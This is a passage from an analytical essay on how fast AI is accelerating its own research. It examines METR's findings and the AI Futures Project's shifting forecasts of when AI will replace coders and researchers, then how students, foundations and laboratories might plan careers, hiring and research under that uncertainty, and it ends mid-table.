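Companies can partly avoid the delay. Researchers can keep looking for better methods while a model trains, so each new model may contain more improvements even if it arrives no sooner. They can also improve a finished model with shorter rounds of reinforcement learning. In the example, a company whose researchers work through the whole 4.2-month cycle does as much research as would have taken 42 months at the old speed. Before AI sped up the work, a cycle contained two months of research, or six if researchers also worked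 throughout the training run. Long training runs therefore limit how often the company gets a better AI to do its research, but they don't set a fixed limit on how much better each one is.

The delay matters more for the feedback loop than for ordinary progress, because a better AI can speed up research only once it has been built. A company that discovers a better method in January may get no help from it until May. Research is therefore more likely to accelerate in steps than along the equation's smooth curve.

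### Harder ideas

If the rate of progress doubles for a year, researchers use up two years' worth of ideas. Whether progress then slows depends on β, which nobody can measure directly from one company's benchmark scores.

METR saw no strong diminishing returns, according to Mowshowitz. This gives some support to the expectation that the loop will continue, but one year is a short test. If the pace has already settled, algorithms that improve 2.5 times as fast imply an aφ/β of only 0.6 in the equation with growing staff and computing power. The loop would need to be about two thirds stronger to keep accelerating without growth in those inputs. If the pace is still rising, the loop may already be stronger than 0.6, and the year of data is consistent with either case.

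According to the subtitle of Cotra's post, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if acceleration compounds. To show that it compounds, METR would have to find that the pace rose again from one period to the next while hiring and computing power grew no faster than before. The rough doubling of the pace is only one increase, so it can't show compounding by itself.

### A later start on reasoning models

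Anthropic's progress may also have sped up for a reason that has little to do with AI doing research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of notes the blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024, looks at each company's models separately on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did not increase then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. If the two speedups had different causes, one might expect the leading models to be improving four times as fast as they were originally, but each company has sped up only once, by about twofold.

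On this view, Anthropic began training reasoning models on a large scale later than OpenAI did. Nobody credits coding agents with the 2024 speed-up, because they were not yet good enough, so they aren't needed to explain a similar one a year later. This fits METR's opinion that other factors mattered in late 2025. It also fits the lower estimate of 1.4 when all developers are included, since a slow period at Anthropic would make its later progress look unusually fast.

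METR answers that the cause has since changed. As Cotra reads the assessment, Anthropic may have sped up at first for a mix of reasons, but AI is probably the main reason it is still improving so fast. This could happen if gains from scaling up reinforcement learning shrank while help from AI grew. *METR Time Horizons* forecast that the effect of reinforcement learning would run out in 2026 or 2027. But it would take some luck for one cause to replace the other so smoothly that the trend stayed roughly straight, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking this happened.

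OpenAI's trend offers a partial test. If scaling up reinforcement learning raises the pace only for a while, OpenAI should have slowed down first, because it started scaling first. If OpenAI slowed and Anthropic didn't, AI assistance would be the more likely explanation for Anthropic's pace. If both keep the same faster pace, the comparison is weak evidence either way, because OpenAI's researchers now get a lot of help from AI too.

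### Why other sciences may follow more slowly

Within AI companies, a faster feedback loop between AI and AI research would shorten the period in which AI makes researchers more valuable. In Tadepalli's model, AI goes from doing half of research tasks to doing 97% in about 13 months. If time horizons doubled twice as quickly, this would take about six and a half months, and researchers' value would still rise and fall by the same amounts.

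Faster AI progress would shorten only part of the wait before machines can replace a biologist. Suppose AI needs four more years at the present pace before it can plan a whole programme of experiments, and laboratories then need three years to install and test the robots that carry them out. Doubling the pace of AI progress reduces the total from seven years to five. If AI also needs four years to replace a mathematician, whose work requires no robots, the same doubling reduces the wait to two years.

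METR's estimate also concerns well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. AI companies have plenty of these, and doing better on them often helps develop the next model. A field biologist has fewer such tasks, so the same gain on AECI may automate less of the biologist's work.

Access is another reason for delay in other fields. An AI company can use a new model in its own research before selling it, and it has to divide its computing power between research and customers. The more useful the model is for building its successor, the more research progress the company gives up by selling computing power to a chemistry department. Chemists might then work with an older model for months while AI researchers use its replacement.

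These delays could shrink if the loop ran for long enough. An AI that is much better at engineering could design cheaper laboratory robots, or predict results well enough that scientists need fewer experiments. General-purpose models have already moved from coding into mathematics and protein design without specialists having to rebuild them. But manufacturing the robots would still take time, and learning how a drug affects patients over five years would still require a five-year trial until AI could predict those effects.

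## How replacement dates are forecast, and how the forecasts have fared

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier by a year or more. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, the team member who expected the fastest progress, had given even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. By November the whole team thought it would probably arrive in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The weight that date deserves depends on what the milestone means and how accurate the team's earlier forecasts have been.

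### What the milestones mean

An Automated Coder (AC) is an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines this more exactly as an AI that, using 5% of a company's computing power and no human coders, would get as much coding done as the company's human coders would without AI.

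A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is the equivalent for AI research as a whole. With a SAR, the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In the team's model, this requires AI to match the top human researcher in research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results.

Both definitions describe what a company would prefer if it had to choose between only AI and only people. A real company can have both, so reaching either milestone doesn't have to lead to layoffs. Suppose a company's coders could produce 100 units of work alone, the AI 110 units alone, and the two together 180. The AI would count as an Automated Coder, but firing the coders would reduce output by 39%.

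The loss could be much larger. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives Kokotajlo's estimate that AI will make coding 20 times faster by the time AC arrives. Under the exact definition, AI working alone has to match only what human coders could do without AI. A company that fired its coders on the day it reached AC might therefore lose the entire 20-fold speedup.

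The dates also assume that AI companies go as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown by companies or governments. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the team made this assumption explicit only in August, when its members realised they had been making different assumptions.

### Extending the time-horizon trend

The simplest method uses a current time horizon, a doubling time and a threshold, which is the horizon at which AI could do the job. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the forecast behind the *AI 2027* scenario, starts with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. It forecasts when a superhuman coder will arrive, a stronger milestone than AC. That milestone requires 30 times as many AI agents as the company has human research engineers, with each agent working 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

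Jurkovic's central estimate of the threshold was a month and a half of human work, and Lifland's was 10 years. Both thought about six months would be enough on a company's real tasks, but Lifland expected AI to need a much longer horizon on METR's test tasks to be equally useful. At 2,000 working hours a year, the thresholds are 250 and 20,000 hours, which are 10 and 16 doublings from 15 minutes. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, AI would reach the first in late 2028 and the second in spring 2031. Their full calculation, which allowed for doublings that get shorter and for AI speeding up its own development, gave both forecasters a median of 2027.

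By August 2026 the team considered the threshold a serious weakness of this method, because no finite horizon might be enough.

### Extending the uplift trend

Coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, has a clearer link to AC. Without AI the uplift is 1, so AI's contribution is the uplift minus 1. If this gain doubles every d months, the time until AC is

months = d × log₂((U_AC − 1) / (U_now − 1))

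Here U_now is today's uplift and U_AC is the uplift when AC arrives. Kokotajlo's central estimates in August were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at AC. The gain (uplift minus 1) therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, which puts AC in May 2028. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

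| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Uplift at AC | Months until AC | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 | April 2030 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.6 months | 20 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

All of these inputs have some support. METR's second trial with software developers estimated uplifts of 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought were too low. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026. The full AI Futures Model gives an uplift of 32 at AC, but it doesn't account for the possibility that AI does some coding tasks less efficiently than people.

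The doubling time comes mainly from Anthropic's surveys, in which the average uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain (uplift minus 1) grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. Claude Mythos Preview was unusually far above Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for this lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because researchers he respects thought the growth was slower.

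Overstated uplift doesn't necessarily distort the trend. If Anthropic's staff always report three times their real gain, then a reported uplift of 4 (a gain of 3) means a real uplift of 2 (a gain of 1). With a five-month doubling time, correcting for this moves the forecast date of AC about eight months later but doesn't change the doubling time. The trend would be wrong if staff had come to exaggerate more as the tools became more impressive.

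### Simulating the feedback

Neither of these extrapolations accounts for AI speeding up its own development. The AI Futures Model does, by simulating the loop described in the previous section with research taste as an extra input. The simulation is run many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, and the median forecast is the date by which half of the runs have reached the milestone.

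The forecasters take only some of the inputs from data. They estimate the rest by judgement and then adjust the results. In December 2025, for example, Lifland moved his median for AC from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data.

The assumed growth curve can matter more to the forecast date than everything else. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the December model predicted AC in 2029 if each doubling of the time horizon was easier than the last, and in 2034 if the horizon grew exponentially. If it grew exponentially at the faster rate of recent years, doubling about every four months, the predicted date was 2030.

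Since August the team has estimated the date of AC separately from time horizons, from uplift and from the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three estimates gave nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker support than three independent forecasts would provide, because Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all of them and the team acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously leaned towards values that confirmed their existing views.

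### Asking experts

Surveys avoid the need for a model, but their answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023, later published by Grace and colleagues) collected answers from 2,778 researchers. Their median forecast was that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but that every occupation would not be fully automatable until 2116. A machine that can do every task better than people should be able to do every occupation, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain except as an effect of wording. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) that even for a single milestone, different ways of asking can shift the estimate by 10 to 15 years.

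Each survey respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts must then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Both steps require judgement, as *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains.

Newer surveys have not fixed these problems. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, less than two years later.

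In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting general questions. They asked for the probability that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

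When the superforecasters were asked to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, they raised their median to 18%, while the experts' median hardly changed, at 20.5%. So the two groups mostly disagreed about whether AI would become that good, rather than about what would follow for AI research. They still disagreed widely about the effects outside research. For every extreme event in the survey, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the superforecasters' median was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. The survey had so few participants that one or two people could move these medians a lot.

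### Later, then earlier

When *AI 2027* was published in April 2025, 2027 was the team's single most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's authors, reports that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project, and suggests treating the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome. The table shows how the two main forecasters' medians have moved since.

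| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | AC | 2030 | mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

The move to later dates in 2025 came mostly from correcting the model. One error overstated how much AI would speed up progress between today and the arrival of a superhuman coder. If the speedup is 1.1 times now and 8.5 times when the superhuman coder arrives, it should be 1.87 times at the halfway point, but the code gave 3.06. This error alone made one median about nine months too early. In December the team replaced the model, which made the date for a superhuman coder about five years later with Lifland's central inputs. Two of those years came from assuming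 that AI speeds up research less before it fully automates coding. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and accounting for the computing power that experiments need added about another.

In 2026, forecasters moved their dates earlier mostly because of new evidence. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites METR's revised time horizons, strong results from new models and the rapid spread of coding agents. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and lowered his threshold for AC from three years of human work to one. If AI's 80% horizon started at one hour and grew exponentially, the shorter doubling time would bring AC forward by about 19 months, and the lower threshold would bring it forward by another six.

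METR's report then contradicted one of the corrections made in December. Lifland and colleagues use it to calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, their August model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The December model's assumption that ideas get harder to find may still be correct, but the model seems to underestimate how much early automation speeds up progress.

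Experts outside the team also moved their forecasts later and then earlier again. Wiblin (2026) recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that he researched an explanation for the shift to later dates, and that the forecasts moved earlier again as he was finishing it.

### Grading AI 2027

Another way to forecast is to check how closely events keep pace with a detailed scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numbers with events and concluded in February 2026 that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, an event that the scenario places 21 months after publication would happen 32 months after it. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75% in July, and in August the team gave a range of 70% to 90%.

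The average combines very different results. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a prediction of 85%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The 80% time horizon was growing at 104% of the predicted pace when compared with a central run of the team's model, but at 66% when compared with the curve on its published graph, which contained an error.

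The blog Second Thoughts objects that the 65% mostly reflects benchmark scores and data centre construction, while uplift, which matters more for replacement, was only 17% of the predicted level. The AI Futures Project replies that its estimate of uplift in early 2025 was too high, because METR had not yet published its first trial with developers. Uplift had therefore grown by late 2025, but only to about the level the team had originally estimated for early 2025.

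An average since April 2025 also doesn't show recent changes. If progress ran at 65% of the predicted pace until the end of 2025 and averaged 75% over the whole period to July 2026, it must have run at about 90% in 2026. The real figure is uncertain because the team changed which predictions it counted, but METR's report also suggests that progress sped up. Lifland and colleagues put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario, though in February it had been one of the scenario's worst predictions.

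### Forecasters who were too slow

Most other forecasters underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that AI's 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. She raised her forecast to more than 100 hours in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

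Her first forecast was reasonable if horizons were returning to their old doubling time, and she had added a few hours in case they weren't. Claude Opus 4.5 had a five-hour horizon in November 2025, and doublings every four months from there would have given about 50 hours by the end of 2026, which was already above her 80th percentile.

Todd made the same mistake in early 2025, when he often chose values halfway between the old trend and the faster one. He compared several groups' forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, followed by AI experts. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and their forecasts were just slightly too high. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, Todd had forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. The actual score was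 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Forecasts that the economy would change little have done better. Todd and most others expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that AI forecasters have a much better record on technical progress than on politics and the economy. This matters because a good forecast of AC does not tell us when a company will stop hiring coders.

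AI programs now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). But nobody yet knows how well they do on conditional questions, which ask what would happen under a stated condition. A date for SAR that assumes no deliberate slowdown is a conditional forecast.

### Which errors grow

When growth is exponential, a mistake about the starting level or the threshold has a limited effect on the date. In the uplift formula, AC arrives one doubling time later if today's gain is half what a forecaster thinks, or if the gain needed for AC is twice as large. The main risk of a larger error comes when uplift is close to 1, because uplifts of 1.04 and 1.2 seem similar but represent gains of 0.04 and 0.2, a fivefold difference.

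An error in the doubling time scales the whole wait. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, AC is 15 months away if the gain doubles every 3.6 months and 30 months away if it doubles every seven. The effect on AI capability at a fixed date is far larger. Uplift in May 2028 would be about 60 with the shorter doubling time and about 9 with the longer one.

Cotra's 2020 forecast failed in this way. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI comparable to the human brain, and her median date for transformative AI was 2050. A retrospective quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* finds that she was close on spending and the price of computing power, but that algorithms improved by 200% a year, not the 30% she assumed. Over five years, efficiency grows 243-fold at the first rate and 3.7-fold at the second.

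Feedback has a less obvious effect. The table shows how long AI would take to reach each of Lifland and Jurkovic's thresholds from their starting point of 15 minutes and 4.5 months.

| Each doubling, compared with the one before | 250-hour threshold | 20,000-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 71 months | 168 months |
| The same | 45 months | 73 months |
| 10% shorter | 29 months | 37 months |
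| 20% shorter | 20 months | 22 months |

An 80-fold disagreement about the threshold changes the date by only two months if each doubling takes 20% less time than the last, but by eight years if each takes 10% more. Strong feedback therefore makes the threshold matter less, but the date then depends heavily on how strong the feedback is. The strength of the feedback matters less as AI gets closer to the milestone, so in the uplift calculation, which has only about four doublings left, making each doubling 10% shorter than the last only brings AC forward from 21 months to 18.

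This also helps explain why the team's members disagree much more about the latest plausible dates than about the earliest. In August they gave these dates for AC:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

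The three forecasters used the same model and had seen the same evidence. Their 10% dates are within five months of each other, but their 90% dates span 40 years. If progress keeps its pace or speeds up, AI soon passes any threshold they consider plausible. If progress slows, small differences in how much it slows shift the forecast date by decades.

### Learning or overreaction

Frequent revision can be a reasonable response to new evidence, and a forecaster who never moved after a year like 2026 would be ignoring that evidence. In December 2025 Kokotajlo said he would shorten his forecast if time horizons kept growing at the recent pace or faster, or if AI revenue grew at least fourfold in 2026. Horizons kept growing at the faster pace, and by July OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion, according to Todd. Kokotajlo's April and August revisions followed from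 evidence he had named in advance, which is a good sign that he was learning.

The November revision is harder to judge. In August Lifland gave AC a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, and SAR is harder to reach. Suppose he gave SAR a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. A consistent forecaster who starts at 15% should later rise above 50% at most 30% of the time, because otherwise the later forecasts would average more than 15%. His jump is therefore surprising, but a careful forecaster might well make one like it.

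The team used several methods for the new date:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI automates | late 2027 |
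| Extending the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

The earliest date is the least reliable. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 4% of the runs showed such a large speed-up. Those runs have unusual combinations of inputs, and the forecasters had little evidence for how likely such extremes were. When the runs also had to match a 1.2-times speed-up in May 2026, the date was later. The other methods support 2027 fairly well, but they rely on recent figures that mostly come from Anthropic.

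Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are changing their forecasts too quickly. He had first accepted that AI might make Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast, then worked out the implications. In the model he uses, larger teams work less efficiently, so making everyone seven times as fast has the same effect as having about 49 times as many staff. Anthropic would then rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount rather than go back from the latest models to GPT-5.2, which by the same calculation means they are only about 1.3 times as fast. SAR would require a company to be willing to give up all its researchers.

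The comparison with GPT-5.2 leaves out that model's own contribution, so 1.3 is too low for the total effect of AI. But it is so far below seven that Tadepalli's doubt seems justified. He also notes that Google DeepMind has caught up on public benchmarks, which is hard to explain if better internal models had given its rivals a decisive lead. METR's report concerns AI research, so it provides little evidence about Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which would match the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

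Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting, but thinks many of the forecast revisions were months overdue, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already described how fast they were moving.

Accounting for METR's uncertainty gives an estimate close to his. Suppose SAR has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if AI progress has really been 1.7 times as fast, and a 20% chance if the figure is nearer 1.3. With equal weight on each, the probability is 40%. The team's model had no record of repeated success in forecasting early automation that would justify giving the higher figure much more weight. However, forecasters who have doubted fast trends since 2025 have usually been wrong, so returning to the August dates would require better evidence than METR's uncertainty alone.

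## Planning careers, hiring and research when the date is uncertain

Forecasts of when machines will replace human researchers can change much faster than a person can train as a researcher. In 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates by a year or more within three months, and the latest dates its members considered plausible were decades apart. A doctorate usually takes four to seven years, and several years in junior posts often follow, so a student who starts in 2027 may not lead a project until the mid-2030s.

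Suppose a six-year doctorate pays $50,000 a year less than the job the student gives up, and that researchers then earn $40,000 a year more than people in that job. At graduation the student is $300,000 behind and needs another seven and a half years to catch up. Someone who starts in January 2027 breaks even in mid-2040. If AI replaces researchers in January 2030, the student will have lost $150,000 by then, and will lose more if the other job outlasts research jobs. People do doctorates for other reasons too, but this one pays off financially only if research jobs last beyond mid-2040.

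### Why today's job market is a poor guide

Current hiring doesn't help much in predicting future demand for researchers. In the imaginary laboratory whose AI improved at a steady rate, demand for researchers rose for four years and was gone by year 8. A student who started a six-year doctorate in year 0 would graduate when demand had halved from its peak. One who started in year 2, encouraged by two years of rising demand, would graduate when the laboratory needed no researchers. Wages can also be misleading, since they may peak shortly before demand disappears.

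A fall in hiring is hard to interpret. Lee (2026), in *Position*, points out that firms often don't use AI for tasks it can do, that official statistics come out late, and that a shortage of workers can lead firms to adopt AI. The relationship between AI and jobs also changes as the models improve, so even an accurate study of how last year's models affected hiring may predict future hiring poorly.

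### What the employment data show

The most detailed evidence comes from US payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) compared occupations by how many of their tasks AI could affect. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Their employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%.

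Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the economy showed no sign of widespread job losses. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and base pay changed little, so someone watching salaries or layoffs would have missed the change. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. It was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers, in occupations where people use AI more to assist their own work.

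We would expect this if AI replaced beginners and complemented their seniors, but the study doesn't establish that AI is the cause. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the gap shrinks when they account for education, and that some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in the payroll data than in national surveys. That difference is concentrated in education, health care and public administration, which employ many researchers. Few people have a doctorate at 25, so the study is better evidence about the assistants and programmers who might become researchers than about researchers themselves.

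French data show a similar pattern. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts ended too, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively was not significantly different from employment elsewhere. If fewer people leave, a firm can hire fewer and stay the same size. In a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms, Genre and Parpais found that firms nonetheless expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

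Canadian evidence is more mixed. Statistics Canada found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). The hiring rate for 15- to 29-year-olds fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could more easily replace people. In coding-intensive jobs the rate fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it was above 5% around 2020 and 2021, when firms may have hired too many people.

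The Bank of Canada, however, found that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations had more trouble finding work. The gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers grew from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 points in 2025, The Logic reports, while the two groups lost or left jobs at nearly the same rates. Both Canadian results could be right. If 100 jobs attract 250 applicants instead of 200, the share who find work drops from 50% to 40% even though firms hire just as many people.

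None of these studies covers researchers separately. If research jobs follow the US and French pattern, applicants for junior posts will notice the effects first, and employment of established researchers could look healthy for years afterwards.

### What enrolment shows

Students have reacted more strongly than employers. In autumn 2026, US undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell more than 12%, while total undergraduate enrolment rose 0.6%, according to preliminary data from the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Computing enrolment had also fallen the year before, by 3.6% to 14% depending on the type of college and degree, the Clearinghouse reports.

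Enrolment reflects what students expect, and they can be wrong. Fear of AI is also only one possible reason for the year's changes across higher education. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) also mentions affordability and limits on federal loans to graduate students.

Doctoral enrolment is a closer measure of the supply of researchers. The number of new full-time doctoral students in science, engineering and health in the US fell by 9.9% in 2025, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master’s and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026). Total doctoral enrolment rose by 0.9%, because most students had started in earlier years. At master's level, much of the decline came from new students on temporary visas, so immigration may explain more of it than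 AI does.

If doctorates take six years, the small intake of 2025 will graduate in 2031. Laboratories will be short of researchers then if AI is still only helping them, but the small intake may have little effect if AI has replaced human researchers.

### A funder's choice

A foundation can hedge more easily than a student can. Suppose a foundation has $12 million in January 2027 and wants to fund as many useful studies as possible by 2045. AI will replace researchers in the foundation's field in January of either 2030 or 2045, and the foundation doesn't know which.

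A foundation with $12 million could train 20 doctoral students at $100,000 each a year for six years. Each would complete a study every two years during training, then one a year on an employer's salary until AI replaced them. The foundation could instead buy computing power now, so that AI working under existing researchers completes studies for $100,000 each. Or it could wait until 2030. If AI has replaced researchers by then, each study would cost $50,000. If it hasn't, half the supervisors would have left for lack of students, so the foundation could train only ten people and would spend the other $6 million on computing at $100,000 a study.

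The table also includes a fourth plan, in which the foundation trains 20 people but keeps the money for their last three years in reserve until a review in 2030.

| Choice in 2027 | Studies if AI replaces researchers in 2030 | Studies if it does so in 2045 | Largest loss from choosing wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train 20 people, all money committed | 30 | 300 | 210 |
| Train 20 people, review in 2030 | 150 | 300 | 90 |
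| Buy computing power | 120 | 120 | 180 |
| Wait until 2030 | 240 | 180 | 120 |

Training with a review is the safest choice given both possible dates. Committing all the money is just as good if AI comes late, but loses 210 of a possible 240 studies if it comes early. Waiting is best if AI comes early, but loses 120 studies if it comes late. On average, training with a review yields more studies than waiting unless the chance of the early date is above 57%. Some forecasters would put the chance higher than that for AI research, but the case for such a high figure is much weaker in field biology, which is harder to automate.

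The review protects the foundation partly by moving the risk to its students, who could lose their funding halfway through a doctorate. Giving each of them $50,000 to retrain would cost $1 million, enough to pay for 20 studies at the 2030 price. The largest loss would then be 110 studies, still slightly less than the loss from waiting.

The result depends most on whether the supervisors stay. If they all stayed, waiting would produce 240 studies under either date and would be the safest choice. One small foundation can therefore reasonably wait while others keep laboratories running, but if every foundation waits, the supervisors leave. Waiting also needs a deadline, because a foundation that held its money until AI arrived might have no completed studies by 2045.

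Buying computing power now does badly here because, if AI comes early, the same money buys twice as much research after 2030, and if AI comes late, trained people produce far more. Buying it now would be as safe as training with a review only if it could deliver a study for about $57,000. A laboratory with many promising experiments waiting and too little computing power might well manage that.

### Research to do now and research to leave

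The foundation also has to decide which studies to pay for first. If a study will cost less once AI can do it, doing it now is worthwhile when

v × T > c − c′

Here v is the value of having the result for one year, T is the number of years until the study gets cheap, c is its cost now, and c′ is its cost then. This ignores interest and assumes the result stays useful.

Suppose a study would cost a foundation $200,000 now but $20,000 once machines can do the research, so waiting saves $180,000. If the result is worth $50,000 a year and that date is 2030, doing the study now gains $150,000 of use, for a net loss of $30,000. If the date is 2045, it gains $900,000 of use, for a net gain of $720,000. The foundation should do the study now unless it is more than 96% sure of the early date. But if the result is worth only $10,000 a year, doing the study now loses $150,000 under the early date and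 breaks even under the late one, so it can wait.

By this reasoning, laboratories can postpone much of their reanalysis, code cleanup and low-priority literature reviews until AI labour is cheaper, but they should start slow measurements now. Delaying the start of a five-year drug trial from 2027 to 2030 moves its end from 2032 to 2035, however cheap analysis becomes. AI also can't record a language after its last speaker has died or measure a glacier after it has melted, and cheap analysis will make such records more valuable.

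Some research needs to be finished by a certain time. A study of how to check research done by AI, for example, is most useful before laboratories rely on that research, so waiting until the study would be cheaper has little benefit.

### If nobody trains the juniors

A laboratory that stops hiring junior researchers saves money immediately and may not miss them for ten years. If progress stalls before AI can do the senior researchers' work, nobody will be ready to replace them when they retire.

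Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models this kind of loss. Let z be people's ability to handle unfamiliar problems, on a scale from 0 to 1. They maintain it by exploring: diagnosing faults, trying alternatives and correcting their own mistakes. If s is the amount of exploring they do, z changes at the rate

η × s × z² × (1 − z) − ρ × (1 − s) × z

The first term is learning and the second is forgetting, with η and ρ setting their speeds. Learning depends on z² because people learn faster when they already have some skill and have skilled colleagues to teach them. If AI supplies answers, exploration falls as its use, a, rises. In Battu's example, s = 0.85 − 0.6a, η is 4 and ρ is 1, which gives these results:

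| Use of AI (a) | Exploration (s) | Ability that people can sustain | Level below which ability collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
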